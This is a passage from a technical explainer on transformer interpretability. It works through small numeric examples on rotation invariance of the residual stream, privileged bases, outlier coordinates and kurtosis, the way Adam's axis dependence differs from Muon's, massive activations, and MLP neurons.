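Without normalization, the same argument would work for any invertible matrix A. We could replace x with Ax, multiply the writing matrices by A and the reading matrices by its inverse, and the changes would cancel as before. Elhage and colleagues (2023) state the argument in this general form. But normalization divides by the root mean square of the stream, and most matrices change that number by a different factor for each vector.

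Let A double the first coordinate in the toy model that chose between "Mary" and "John". The final stream (7, 1) becomes (14, 1), and the difference direction (1, 2) becomes (0.5, 2), so their dot product is still 9. But the scale rises from 5 to 9.92, so the logit difference falls from 1.8 to 0.91. We can't correct for this by multiplying the unembedding by a constant, because the factor by which the scale grows depends on the input. For example, a stream of (1, 7) would become (2, 7), and its scale would rise only from 5 to 5.15.

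A matrix that changes every vector's scale by the same factor is a rotation, possibly combined with a uniform stretch. The stretch doesn't affect the logits, because normalization divides it out (apart from a tiny constant that most implementations add to avoid dividing by zero). Doubling everything that the components write to the stream would therefore leave the predictions the same, so the length of a head's output is meaningful only relative to the length of the stream vector it is added to.

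The gain needs separate treatment because it multiplies each coordinate by its own number. With a gain of (2, 1), the vector (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), which R turns into (1.2, 1.6). Rotating first gives (0.6, 0.8), which the gain turns into (1.2, 0.8). Folding the gain into the matrices that read the normalized stream avoids this problem, because the product is an ordinary matrix that can absorb the rotation. A model that keeps the gain as a separate list of multipliers can't be rotated this way, since the rotated gain would usually be a full matrix. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) therefore counts gains among the things that can fix the axes. The paper also uses an unembedding matrix that stays frozen during training, which has the same effect because it can't rotate with the rest of the model.

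LayerNorm further complicates the argument because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates. For example, the vector (3, 1, −1, 5) has mean 2. Applying R to its last two coordinates gives (3, 1, −4.6, 2.2), which has the same length, 6, but a mean of 0.4, so LayerNorm would subtract a different amount and divide by a different number. LayerNorm commutes only with rotations that map the vector (1, 1, …, 1) to itself or its negative.

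Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the mean earlier, from every embedding vector and from the output of every layer, so the stream always has a mean of zero. The standard deviation of a vector with mean zero equals its root mean square, so LayerNorm then acts like RMSNorm, which allows any rotation. Mean subtraction does single out one direction, but that direction makes the same angle with every axis, so it gives us no reason to expect the 300th coordinate to behave differently from the 299th.

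### The worked example in rotated axes

Applying R to the whole toy model leaves head A's direct logit attribution unchanged. Head A's output goes from (4, 2) to (0.8, 4.4), and the difference direction goes from (1, 2) to (−1, 2). Their dot product is 8 both before the rotation (4 + 4) and after it (−0.8 + 8.8). The final stream goes from (7, 1) to (3.4, 6.2), but its root mean square is still 5, so head A still contributes 8/5 = 1.6 to the logit difference.

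The table splits every component's attribution by coordinate, before and after the rotation.

| Component | DLA | Coordinate 1, before | Coordinate 2, before | Coordinate 1, after | Coordinate 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| Head A | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.16 | 1.76 |
| Head B | −0.6 | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.04 | −0.56 |
| MLP | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.08 | 0.88 |
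| Sum | 1.8 | 1.40 | 0.40 | −0.68 | 2.48 |

The two models have identical attributions to components but different attributions to coordinates. Before the rotation, the first coordinate supplies most of the preference for "Mary", and afterwards it counts against "Mary". If we instead turned the axes until the first one ran along the difference direction, the first coordinate would supply the entire 1.8 and the second nothing.

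In general, (Ru) · (Ro) = u · o for any unembedding row u and any output o, and the scale s stays the same. DLA is computed only from these dot products and s, so it doesn't depend on the axes. The same holds for the splits by source position and by neuron, because each of their terms is also the dot product of a written vector with an unembedding direction. Ablating a component also has the same effect in both models, but setting one coordinate of the stream to zero generally doesn't.

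### Why neurons are different

Suppose two neurons receive the inputs 2 and −1. ReLU turns (2, −1) into (2, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by R, they become (2, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged because neither number is negative. Rotating back then gives (2, −1) instead of (2, 0). So rotating the neurons' activations changes what the layer computes, and no adjustment to the matrices on either side can undo the change for every input.

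We can still change the activations in more limited ways without changing the layer's output. A function that acts on each coordinate separately commutes with reordering the coordinates, a fact used in the proof in *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), so we can renumber the neurons of a layer. With ReLU, we can also double a neuron's read vector and halve its write vector. Neither change mixes neurons, so the set of axes stays the same.

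Another example suggests why the activation function would encourage features to lie along these axes. Suppose a layer has to pass on two features with strengths 1 and 2. If each feature has its own neuron, the activations are (1, 2) and ReLU leaves them unchanged. If the features lie along directions rotated by R, the neurons receive (−1, 2), ReLU turns this into (0, 2), and rotating back gives (1.6, 1.2), so both strengths are wrong and the weaker feature appears to be the stronger one. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the effect to a processor whose instructions act on whole bytes, which gives programmers a reason to keep related information in one byte.

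Whether a network has a privileged basis affects how researchers can study its weights. *Toy Models of Superposition* includes models without one, in which a matrix W maps features to hidden coordinates, and replacing W with OW for any rotation O gives the same behaviour. The entries of W are therefore hard to interpret, so the paper mostly examines WᵀW, which contains the dot products between features and doesn't depend on O. When the hidden layer has a ReLU, each entry of W connects a feature to a particular neuron, and researchers can interpret it directly.

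### Privileged, aligned and interpretable

Researchers often use "privileged basis" loosely for three different properties. A basis is privileged if something in the architecture or training singles out its axes. Activations are aligned with the axes if, in a trained model, features or unusually large values lie along them more often than along random directions. A coordinate is interpretable if a person can say what it represents.

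A network with ReLU neurons has privileged axes before training begins, when its weights are random and no features align with those axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) accordingly treats alignment as an effect of the privileged basis. Its experiments use autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their input, with activation functions whose privileged directions the experimenter can rotate, add or remove. If the activations align with these directions however they are set, the activation function is the likely cause. The paper also tests a model with no activation function just before the measured layer, because a function that limits the range of its outputs could make them look aligned without any learning.

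Neurons aren't guaranteed to be interpretable even if features align with them. Olah acknowledges that many neurons are polysemantic, even though the activation function encourages features to align with neurons.

Coordinates can also be interpretable without being privileged. Olah imagines a word embedding with separate directions for singular and plural, male and female, and large and small. Rotating the embedding to make these directions the axes would give each of those coordinates a clear meaning. The basis would still not be privileged, because the researcher chose the axes and nothing in the model singles them out. The rotation argument therefore shows only that the architecture gives us no reason to look for meaningful directions along the stored coordinates, though the residual stream may still have such directions.

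### Measurements that depend on the axes

Each vector inside a model can be changed in certain ways without changing the model's function. If a measurement gives different answers before and after such a change, it describes one way of writing down the model, not the function itself. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measurements by which changes leave them the same. The table lists some of these measurements.

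| Measurement | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| Dot product of a read vector with a write vector | any invertible matrix |
| Number of dimensions that a set of vectors spans | any invertible matrix |
| Cosine similarity | rotation and uniform stretching |
| Length of a vector, distance between two vectors | rotation |
| Sum of absolute coordinates | reordering coordinates and flipping their signs |

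The first row depends on read and write vectors changing differently. When a matrix A turns the stream x into Ax, a write vector v becomes Av, but a read vector k has to become A⁻ᵀk (the inverse of A, transposed) for its dot product with the stream to stay the same. If A doubles the first coordinate of the stream, for example, the first coordinate of every read vector halves. For a rotation, A⁻ᵀ = A, so read and write vectors rotate together and the difference is easy to overlook.

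Because of normalization, we can only rotate or uniformly scale the residual stream without changing what the model computes, so cosine similarities there are the same in all equivalent versions of the model. We can change queries and keys more freely, because a head uses them only through their dot product. We can multiply a head's keys by any invertible matrix if we multiply its queries by the inverse transpose.

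Suppose a head has the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the query (4, 1). The dot products are 5 and 3, and the cosine similarity of the keys is 0. If we double the first coordinate of every key and halve that of every query, the keys become (2, 1) and (2, −1) and the query becomes (2, 1). The dot products are still 5 and 3, but the cosine similarity of the keys rises to 0.6.

This matters for KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding some keys based on their cosine similarity to others. Yao and colleagues point out that it could discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function. They argue that cosine similarity doesn't explain why KeyDiff works well in practice, though they don't dispute that it does. They propose instead measuring how much the attention scores would change, on average over the model's queries, if one key replaced the other. For the query above, the change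 is 2 in both versions.

Rotary position embeddings, which many current models use, reduce this freedom. They encode position by rotating pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys through an angle that depends on the position and the pair. Yao and colleagues show that, if every pair rotates at its own rate, we can still turn and stretch each pair separately but can't mix one pair with another. Queries and keys in these models therefore have privileged planes, but no privileged axes within a plane. Cosine similarity is still unreliable, because we can stretch one plane without stretching the others.

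### The causal inner product

A similar problem arises at the model's output, even though the stream allows only rotations. For example, the unembedding rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular if we leave a final gain of (2, 1) in the normalization step. Folding the gain into the unembedding doesn't change the logits, but the rows become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.6.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) make the general point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that the training loss depends on the final vector λ and the unembedding vectors γ only through the probabilities. Replacing every γ with Aγ + β and every λ with A⁻ᵀλ leaves the probabilities unchanged for any invertible matrix A and constant vector β. So the loss gives no reason to expect ordinary angles between unembedding vectors to reflect meaning. This argument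 is only about the loss. In a real transformer, the last normalization step can't produce the final vectors that most choices of A would require.

To choose a more meaningful way of measuring angles, Park and colleagues start from pairs of concepts that can vary independently, which they call causally separable. Gender and language are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product is a replacement for the dot product under which the directions of any two causally separable concepts are perpendicular. They also assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing one such concept tells us little about the other. This leads them to

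⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ C⁻¹ γ′,

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how they spread out in each direction. If we replace every γ with Aγ, C becomes A C Aᵀ and the changes cancel, so this product is the same for every invertible A. The requirement of perpendicular concepts doesn't settle the formula completely. It leaves one free number for each dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without a principled reason for doing so.

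Suppose the vocabulary consists of "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (2, 0), "roi" at (2, 2) and "reine" at (4, 2). The gender direction is (2, 0) and the language direction is (2, 2), so the ordinary angle between them is 45 degrees. The covariance matrix is [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and its inverse is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]. Multiplying the language direction by the inverse gives (0, 2), whose dot product with (2, 0) is zero, so the two directions are perpendicular under the causal inner product.

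The same calculation gives the vector to add to the final vector to change one concept without the other. In this example, it differs from the direction that detects the concept. Adding the gender direction (2, 0) would raise "queen" by 4 relative to "king", but would also raise "roi" by 4 relative to "king". Multiplying (2, 0) by the inverse covariance gives (2, −2). Adding this vector also raises "queen" by 4 relative to "king", but leaves the difference between "roi" and "king" unchanged.

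Park and colleagues tested these ideas on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, each defined by pairs of words. They compared each pair with a direction estimated from the concept's other pairs. For 26 of the concepts, the pairs lined up with that direction much better than random word pairs did. Most of the concepts were also nearly perpendicular to one another under the causal inner product. When the researchers added the male-to-female vector to the final vector for "Long live the", the top prediction changed from "king" to "queen". On similar prompts, the preference between "king" and "King" stayed about the same after this addition.

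However, near-perpendicularity is weak evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* examined this paper and a follow-up, using the follow-up's code on the Gemma-2B model. The vectors for joy words and sadness words were nearly perpendicular, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. Categories of unrelated words, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", were also nearly perpendicular. Even random, untrained unembedding vectors gave the same pattern. Multiplying by the inverse covariance spreads the vectors out evenly, and random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically about 0.016.

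This would also explain why changing the gender didn't affect capitalization, since an arbitrary vector probably wouldn't have affected it either. The agreement between word pairs for the same concept is harder to explain that way, because independent random differences wouldn't share a direction. Park and colleagues studied only the final layer, where the covariance matrix comes from the unembedding vectors. They leave open how to choose an inner product for earlier layers.

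## Why trained residual streams still favour some coordinates

The architecture gives no coordinate of the residual stream a special role, but Tim Dettmers reported that in large trained transformers, certain coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues tried to explain this finding because it contradicted their view that the stream has no privileged basis.

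### Why large coordinates are surprising

A model might well represent some feature with a very long vector, but the vector's length doesn't explain why it lies along an axis. A random unit vector in d dimensions has coordinates of about 1/√d in size. For d = 1,280 that is about 0.028, so a feature of length 100 in a random direction would add or subtract about 2.8 at every coordinate. If all features were spread out like this, the largest of the 1,280 coordinates would usually be only about 3.5 times their root mean square. A coordinate 20 times larger than all the others means that something has aligned the vector with the stored axes.

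### Kurtosis as a test

Counting large coordinates requires a threshold, and any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues therefore also used kurtosis, which measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by its extremes:

K = average of (x − μ)⁴ / [average of (x − μ)²]²,

where μ is the mean of the numbers. They treat the coordinates of one token's stream vector as the set of numbers, and average K over many tokens. If 1,280 coordinates follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), K is about 3. If we then set one of them to 20 times the standard deviation of the rest, K rises to about 74.

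The expected value of 3 for a stream without privileged axes follows in three steps:

1. Without privileged axes, each feature's direction is random relative to the coordinates.
2. We can produce a random direction by drawing every coordinate separately from a Gaussian distribution and rescaling the result to length 1. The coordinates of each feature's vector therefore look like Gaussian samples.
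3. The stream is a sum of such vectors. A sum of independent Gaussian variables is again Gaussian, and a Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

An average well above 3 is therefore evidence of a privileged basis, but an average of 3 doesn't rule one out. K would still be 3 if each coordinate held its own feature and the features' strengths happened to follow a bell curve. Elhage and colleagues consider this unlikely because they expect most features to be absent on most inputs, which would produce more extreme values.

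Kurtosis also depends on the model's width, d. A vector with a single nonzero coordinate has a kurtosis of about d, so a wide model can reach much higher values than a narrow one. Some papers subtract 3 and report "excess kurtosis", which has a neutral value of 0.

### Ruling out normalization and rounding

Elhage and colleagues ran their experiments on a language model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value exceeded 6 anywhere in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates, and the kurtosis was far above 3. When they applied a fixed random rotation to the same vectors, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, as expected from the argument.

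"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" first considers normalization as the cause, because LayerNorm's mean subtraction and separate gain for each coordinate depend on the axes. A model trained with RMSNorm and a single gain for the whole vector performed as well as the original, and its coordinates were, if anything, slightly more extreme. LayerNorm's small axis dependence was therefore not needed to produce the outliers.

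Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested that the limited precision of computer arithmetic was another cause. Adding a very small number to a very large one loses digits, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. If a trained model relied on this, rotating its residual stream should hurt its predictions, but the rotation barely changed the loss.

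Rounding could still matter during training, when gradients also vary widely in size. To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained two more models in which fixed random rotations separated the axes of the stream from the axes in which the layers' weights are stored. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer used the same rotation when reading from the stream and undid it when writing. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write had its own rotation. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original, so training doesn't need a privileged basis.

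| Model | Kurtosis in the stream's axes | Kurtosis in the axes of the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | far above 3 | the same axes |
| Shared rotation | about 3 | similar to the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | about 3 | slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

In the shared-rotation model, the outliers disappeared from the coordinates in which the model stores and sums the stream, where a rounding problem in the sum would arise, and reappeared in the coordinates that the weight matrices use. With independent rotations, the layers had no common axes, and almost no outliers formed. A single layer seems to favour its own axes only slightly, and large outliers need many layers that favour the same ones.

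The most likely cause was therefore something that acts on the stored weights, and the strongest remaining candidate was the Adam optimizer. Elhage and colleagues reached this conclusion by elimination and called it provisional. They had not trained a model with a different optimizer, and they allowed for another, unidentified mechanism.

### How Adam depends on the axes

Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. Its usual form is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a random batch of data at each step. Adam instead keeps two running averages for every weight, m for the gradient and v for its square, and changes the weight by

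−η · m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. On the first step, once Adam has corrected for the averages starting at zero, m equals the gradient and √v its absolute value. Every weight with a nonzero gradient then moves by about η, however large or small its gradient is.

If two weights have the gradient (3, 4), SGD takes the step (3, 4) and Adam takes a step of about (1, 1), leaving out the learning rate and the minus sign. If we rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), SGD takes the step (5, 0), which is the same step in the new axes. Adam takes the step (1, 0), which points along the gradient and is (0.6, 0.8) in the original axes. The two Adam steps differ in length and by about 8 degrees in direction. For a gradient of (1, 0.01), Adam would again step by about (1, 1), about 44 degrees away from the gradient.

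Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces Adam's dependence on the basis to its squaring of each gradient coordinate. Rotating a vector and then squaring its coordinates generally gives a different result from squaring first and then rotating. Reordering the coordinates only reorders their squares, and flipping their signs leaves the squares unchanged. These are the only changes of axes that don't affect Adam's behaviour.

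Over many steps, the division also favours weak gradients that always point the same way. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 0.001 at every step, while another's alternates between 1 and −1. For the first weight, m and √v are both 0.001, so Adam moves it at full speed. For the second, m is close to 0 and √v is 1, so it barely moves. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, both weights receive a mixture of the two gradients. Each has m of about 0.0007 and √v of about 0.7, so the steady gradient moves them only about a thousandth as fast. Adam therefore fully amplifies a weak, steady gradient only if it lies along an axis. This makes it plausible that Adam builds up large values on single coordinates, although the two-weight example is far simpler than a transformer.

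### Training with other optimizers

One way to test whether the optimizer causes this is to train the same model with an optimizer that doesn't depend on the axes. In a 12-million-parameter transformer learning to write simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 during training with Adam but stayed at about 0 with SGD and momentum (a running average of past gradients). SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so this test is practical only for small models.

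Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, made the comparison in GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. They also designed an optimizer, OrthoAdam, to separate Adam's speed from its choice of axes. For each set of weights, OrthoAdam rotates the gradient by a fixed random matrix, calculates Adam's step in the rotated axes and rotates the step back. It still depends on a choice of axes, but no longer on those in which the weights are stored. Perplexity in the table is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

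| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (Adam without the running average of the gradient) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times as long | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times as long | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam removed the outliers and barely worsened the predictions. But all five models also had two architectural changes: their normalization used one gain for all coordinates, and their attention heads used "softmax-1", which adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax so that a head's weights can add up to less than 1. When Kaul and colleagues restored separate gains for each coordinate in RMSNorm, kurtosis was 381 under OrthoAdam, compared with 230 under Adam in the same architecture. With LayerNorm it was 188, compared with 245. Separate gains and Adam therefore each seem able to single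 out axes without the other.

Restoring the ordinary softmax raised the kurtosis to 323, even with OrthoAdam and a single gain. This is harder to explain, because softmax acts on attention weights and doesn't refer to the stream's coordinates. In longer runs with a GPT-2-style model of the same size, most of these outliers were at the first position. OrthoAdam with ordinary softmax lowered the kurtosis there only from 515 to 446, compared with a drop from 142 to 20 across all later positions. In a Llama-2-style model, it made practically no difference at the first position or at later ones. Adam's running averages therefore can't fully explain the outliers, and we don't yet know what ties the remaining ones to the axes.

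With all the changes combined, the results also held in larger models. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1 at the first position and from 352 to 3.0 at the others, while perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3.

Singh's experiments isolate Adam's dependence on axes more precisely, but in a different part of the model. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two models in each pair started with query and key matrices that differed by a rotation inside each attention head, so they computed the same function. After one step with Adam, their logits differed about 10,000 times as much as those of a control pair separated by tiny random changes to the weights. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. Pairs trained with SGD, or with a version of Adam that uses one shared divisor for all weights,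 stayed as close as the controls. Adam therefore depends on the axes because it uses a separate divisor for each weight.

Singh found the same effect in LoRA, a way of fine-tuning a model by adding the product of two thin matrices to its weights. None of these experiments rotated the residual stream or measured its outliers. They show that Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes even when the loss does not, but they don't show that this dependence makes some coordinates 20 times larger than the others.

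### Pretraining with Muon

Engineers want to avoid outliers because outliers make activations harder to store in few bits. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. Spread over the range from −20 to 20, these lie about 2.7 apart, so most coordinates of ordinary size get rounded to zero. *QuaRot* rotates the model after training to deal with this. Its 4-bit version of LLaMA-2 70B retained 99% of the original's performance on tasks without examples in the prompt. Since a rotation preserves the vectors' lengths, the difficulty must come from how they align with the axes.

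Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tried to prevent outliers from forming. They used Muon, an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Muon takes the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ of the gradient matrix's running average and uses UVᵀ as the step. This keeps the directions in which the gradient acts but gives them all the same strength. For the one-row matrix (3, 4), the step is (0.6, 0.8). If the axes are rotated so that the matrix becomes (5, 0), the step becomes (1, 0), which is the same step in the new coordinates. Muon therefore avoids the dependence on the choice of axes that Adam showed with this gradient.

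In models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 0.04 with the full method, at nearly the same benchmark scores. Besides changing the optimizer, the full method gives each normalization step a single gain and inserts a learned matrix after the embedding and another before the unembedding. To save computation, it still trains the embeddings with Adam, so it includes these matrices, which can spread any resulting outliers over many coordinates.

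Replacing Adam with Muon alone was not enough to prevent outliers. The partial combinations that used Muon still had excess kurtosis between 67 and 1,575. This agrees with Kaul and colleagues' finding that changing the optimizer helps only if the architecture has no other source of preferred axes. The full method also stayed free of outliers in a longer run on a trillion tokens.

Later comparisons are less favourable to Muon. *S2D* (2026) reports large activation outliers under both Muon and AdamW, the common variant of Adam that also shrinks all weights a little at each step. It also finds that outliers in the image-and-text models CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2 worsen with more extensive pretraining. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Muon with Adam for fine-tuning on eight benchmarks. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly lower with Adam on two, and nearly equal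 on the other two. Fine-tuning is a weak test, however, because the model's earlier training may already have produced the outliers.

The architecture can also keep outliers small. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) trained a modified transformer on 420 billion tokens, and its kurtosis stayed orders of magnitude below that of a Llama baseline. An optimizer that depends on the axes may make alignment possible, but the size of the aligned values also depends on the rest of the model.

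### Massive activations

The most extreme values, called massive activations, occur at only a few tokens, usually the first token of a text or a delimiter such as a full stop. A common definition requires an absolute value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. Outlier coordinates in the broader sense are less extreme but are large on most tokens.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, followed massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the second layer's MLP writes them into the stream. The layers in between add values hundreds of times smaller to the same coordinates. The MLP of the 31st of 32 layers then writes nearly the same values with the opposite sign, which removes them before the final prediction. Janiak and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation, on a much smaller scale, in a four-layer model. *A Single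 Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces massive activations to one layer, from which they pass on through the stream.

Sun and colleagues explain why several coordinates become massive together. On the affected tokens, the gated neurons of the early MLP multiply two nearly proportional numbers, so the MLP behaves like a quadratic function. Its output at an affected coordinate k is roughly

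λ_k (s · h)²,

where h is the normalized stream, λ_k is a large constant and s is a direction that all the affected coordinates share. A token that lies three times as far along s gets nine times the output, at all these coordinates at once and always in the same proportions.

The next normalization step makes the vectors for such tokens almost identical. For example, the streams (1, 2, −1, 1000) and (−3, 1, 2, 1000) each have a root mean square of about 500, and dividing by it gives (0.002, 0.004, −0.002, 2) and (−0.006, 0.002, 0.004, 2). Later layers therefore receive nearly the same vector whatever the text is, and Sun and colleagues describe this vector as working like an extra model parameter.

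Attention heads can use such a token as an attention sink, a position that receives a lot of attention regardless of its content. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. But neither phenomenon requires the other. Sun and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing the normalization, and the sinks remained. Park and colleagues' model without outliers also has sinks. In Kaul and colleagues' models, softmax-1 nearly eliminated attention to the first token, but large outliers remained.

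*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes a debate over whether massive activations are an artifact or serve a function, such as regulating gradients during training. A long vector at a sink token reduces the gradient that reaches it, because normalization divides both the vector and the gradient by the same scale. But Sun and colleagues suppressed massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text, so a model evidently doesn't need them to predict text well.

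### Which coordinates become large

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared models that differed only in the random seed for training. They recorded the three largest coordinates at the sink token of Pythia-410m:

| Training run | Largest coordinates |
|---|---|
| Default seed | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

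The three runs have no favoured coordinate in common. In the default run, the coordinates favoured at the end of training were already in the top three after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps, and they were the same across ten unrelated passages of text. Training therefore settles on particular coordinates early and keeps them, but which ones varies by chance from run to run.

McClendon and colleagues also measured what keeps these coordinates large. A coordinate's size depends on the weights w that write to it. AdamW shrinks these weights at each step at a rate set by the decay coefficient λ, while the gradient g may push them to grow. They express the growth as a fraction of the weights' current size:

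G = −(w · g) / ‖w‖².

Leaving other effects aside, the weights grow if G is greater than λ and shrink if it is smaller. In Pythia, λ was 0.01, while G for the large coordinates was only about 0.0001 when calculated from the raw gradient, too small to maintain them. After AdamW's division by the typical gradient size, G exceeded 0.01 for the large coordinates and stayed near zero for random ones. Pythia therefore shows the same amplification of a weak, steady gradient as the two-weight example. This is evidence that Adam sustains outliers once they exist, but the calculation couldn't distinguish the coordinates that stayed large from some that later collapsed.

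Weight decay limits the overall growth of activations. McClendon and colleagues continued training a 51-million-parameter model from near the point where its activations were largest. At the same constant learning rate, the median activation kept rising without weight decay and fell by 11% with it.

### What outlier coordinates do

An outlier coordinate could be a harmless by-product of training, or the model could use it. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues investigated this in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025), which studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median absolute value over 50,000 Wikipedia passages was in the top 1% of all absolute values in that layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers, out of several thousand coordinates. The table gives the next-token accuracy of six of the models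 when they are intact, when the outlier coordinates are set to zero, and when all the other coordinates are set to zero.

| Model | Outlier coordinates | Complete | Without outliers | Only outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
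| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Setting the same number of random coordinates to zero never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In most of the models, the outlier coordinates favour common words. Pythia-12B normally predicted 7,504 different tokens over the 50,000 passages. Without these coordinates it predicted 11,116, and with only these coordinates it predicted 195, most often "the".

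Macocco and colleagues then split the logits by coordinate instead of by component. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier coordinates contributed about as much to the logits of the common tokens they favour as the other 5,084 coordinates combined. A rotation would change this split, but the split is informative here because training has concentrated this contribution on a few of the stored coordinates.

Three models don't fit this account well. In OPT-13B, the outliers' contributions to the logit of their favoured token nearly cancel, which would explain why removing them has so little effect. Gemma-9B behaves similarly. StableLM-12B loses a lot of accuracy without its outliers, but it then predicts fewer distinct tokens instead of more. The ablation also zeroes coordinates that are large on most inputs, so it removes a constant contribution that mean ablation would have kept.

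### Whether an outlier coordinate has a meaning

Large values make a coordinate easy to find, but working out what it represents takes other evidence. Coordinate 275 in a model the size of GPT-2 small is one of the clearer cases. The model's unembedding has no bias, so the model can't store token frequencies there. When the final residual stream vector points entirely in the negative direction of coordinate 275, the model predicts roughly the overall frequencies of tokens in its training text. Neurons in the last MLP push the coordinate further down in ambiguous contexts and back up when they detect something specific, so its value roughly tracks the model's uncertainty.

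The pattern at coordinate 275 began with the random initial weights, which gave the embedding of "the" a value of −3.72 there, the most extreme of its 768 values. Because "the" makes up more than 3% of the training text, it pulled the coordinate's average clearly below zero. In the first training step, tokens that often follow "the" received lower unembedding values at this coordinate, and most other tokens received higher ones. Tokens that often follow "the" also tend to be common overall, so lowering coordinate 275 now made common tokens more likely. In the second step, the MLP neurons learned to lower it on about 98% of inputs, which strengthened the pattern.

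This history explains why the role went to coordinate 275, but it doesn't fully explain why the role stayed so close to a single coordinate. The initial embedding of "the" had values at all 768 coordinates, and an optimizer that treats all directions alike would probably reinforce that whole vector.

Even here, the coordinate alone doesn't capture the whole concept of uncertainty, which in this model is a direction that happens to lie near a few axes. The vector that best reproduces the token frequencies puts about half of its weight on coordinate 275 and about a quarter each on coordinates 360 and 573. Coordinate 360 favours words that begin a document, and coordinate 573 favours fragments from the middle of words.

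Other important directions lie further from the outlier coordinates. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) examines a direction in the stream that is linked to the thresholds of MLP neurons. The twenty largest outlier coordinates of the last layer account for 10% to 23% of this direction's squared length, compared with 0.8% for a direction spread evenly over all coordinates. More than three quarters of its squared length therefore lies in other coordinates.

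## MLP neurons as units of interpretation

The residual stream coordinates that become outliers vary from one training run to the next. Researchers have a stronger reason to study individual MLP neurons, because the activation function gives the neurons a privileged basis before training begins. Researchers still have to determine by experiment how often a trained network represents one understandable feature with one neuron.

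### What the activation function rewards

Giving a feature its own neuron makes it easier to separate from noise. Suppose a layer has four ReLU neurons, each with a bias of −1, so each passes on only the part of its input above 1. A feature of length 2 that lies on the first neuron gives the input (2, 0, 0, 0) and the output (1, 0, 0, 0). Noise of 0.9 on any neuron disappears. If the same feature lies along the diagonal, the input is (1, 1, 1, 1), which also has length 2, but all four outputs are zero. A lower threshold would let the feature through, along with some of the noise.

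The gated neurons in most current models multiply two dot products. Even without a nonlinear function, this multiplication would make the neuron basis privileged, because it also works coordinate by coordinate. For example, if two neurons have first dot products (2, 1) and second dot products (1, 3), their products are (2, 3). Applying the rotation R from the earlier examples to both lists gives (0.4, 2.2) and (−1.8, 2.6). The products are then (−0.72, 5.72), which rotate back to about (4.1, 4.0) rather than (2, 3).

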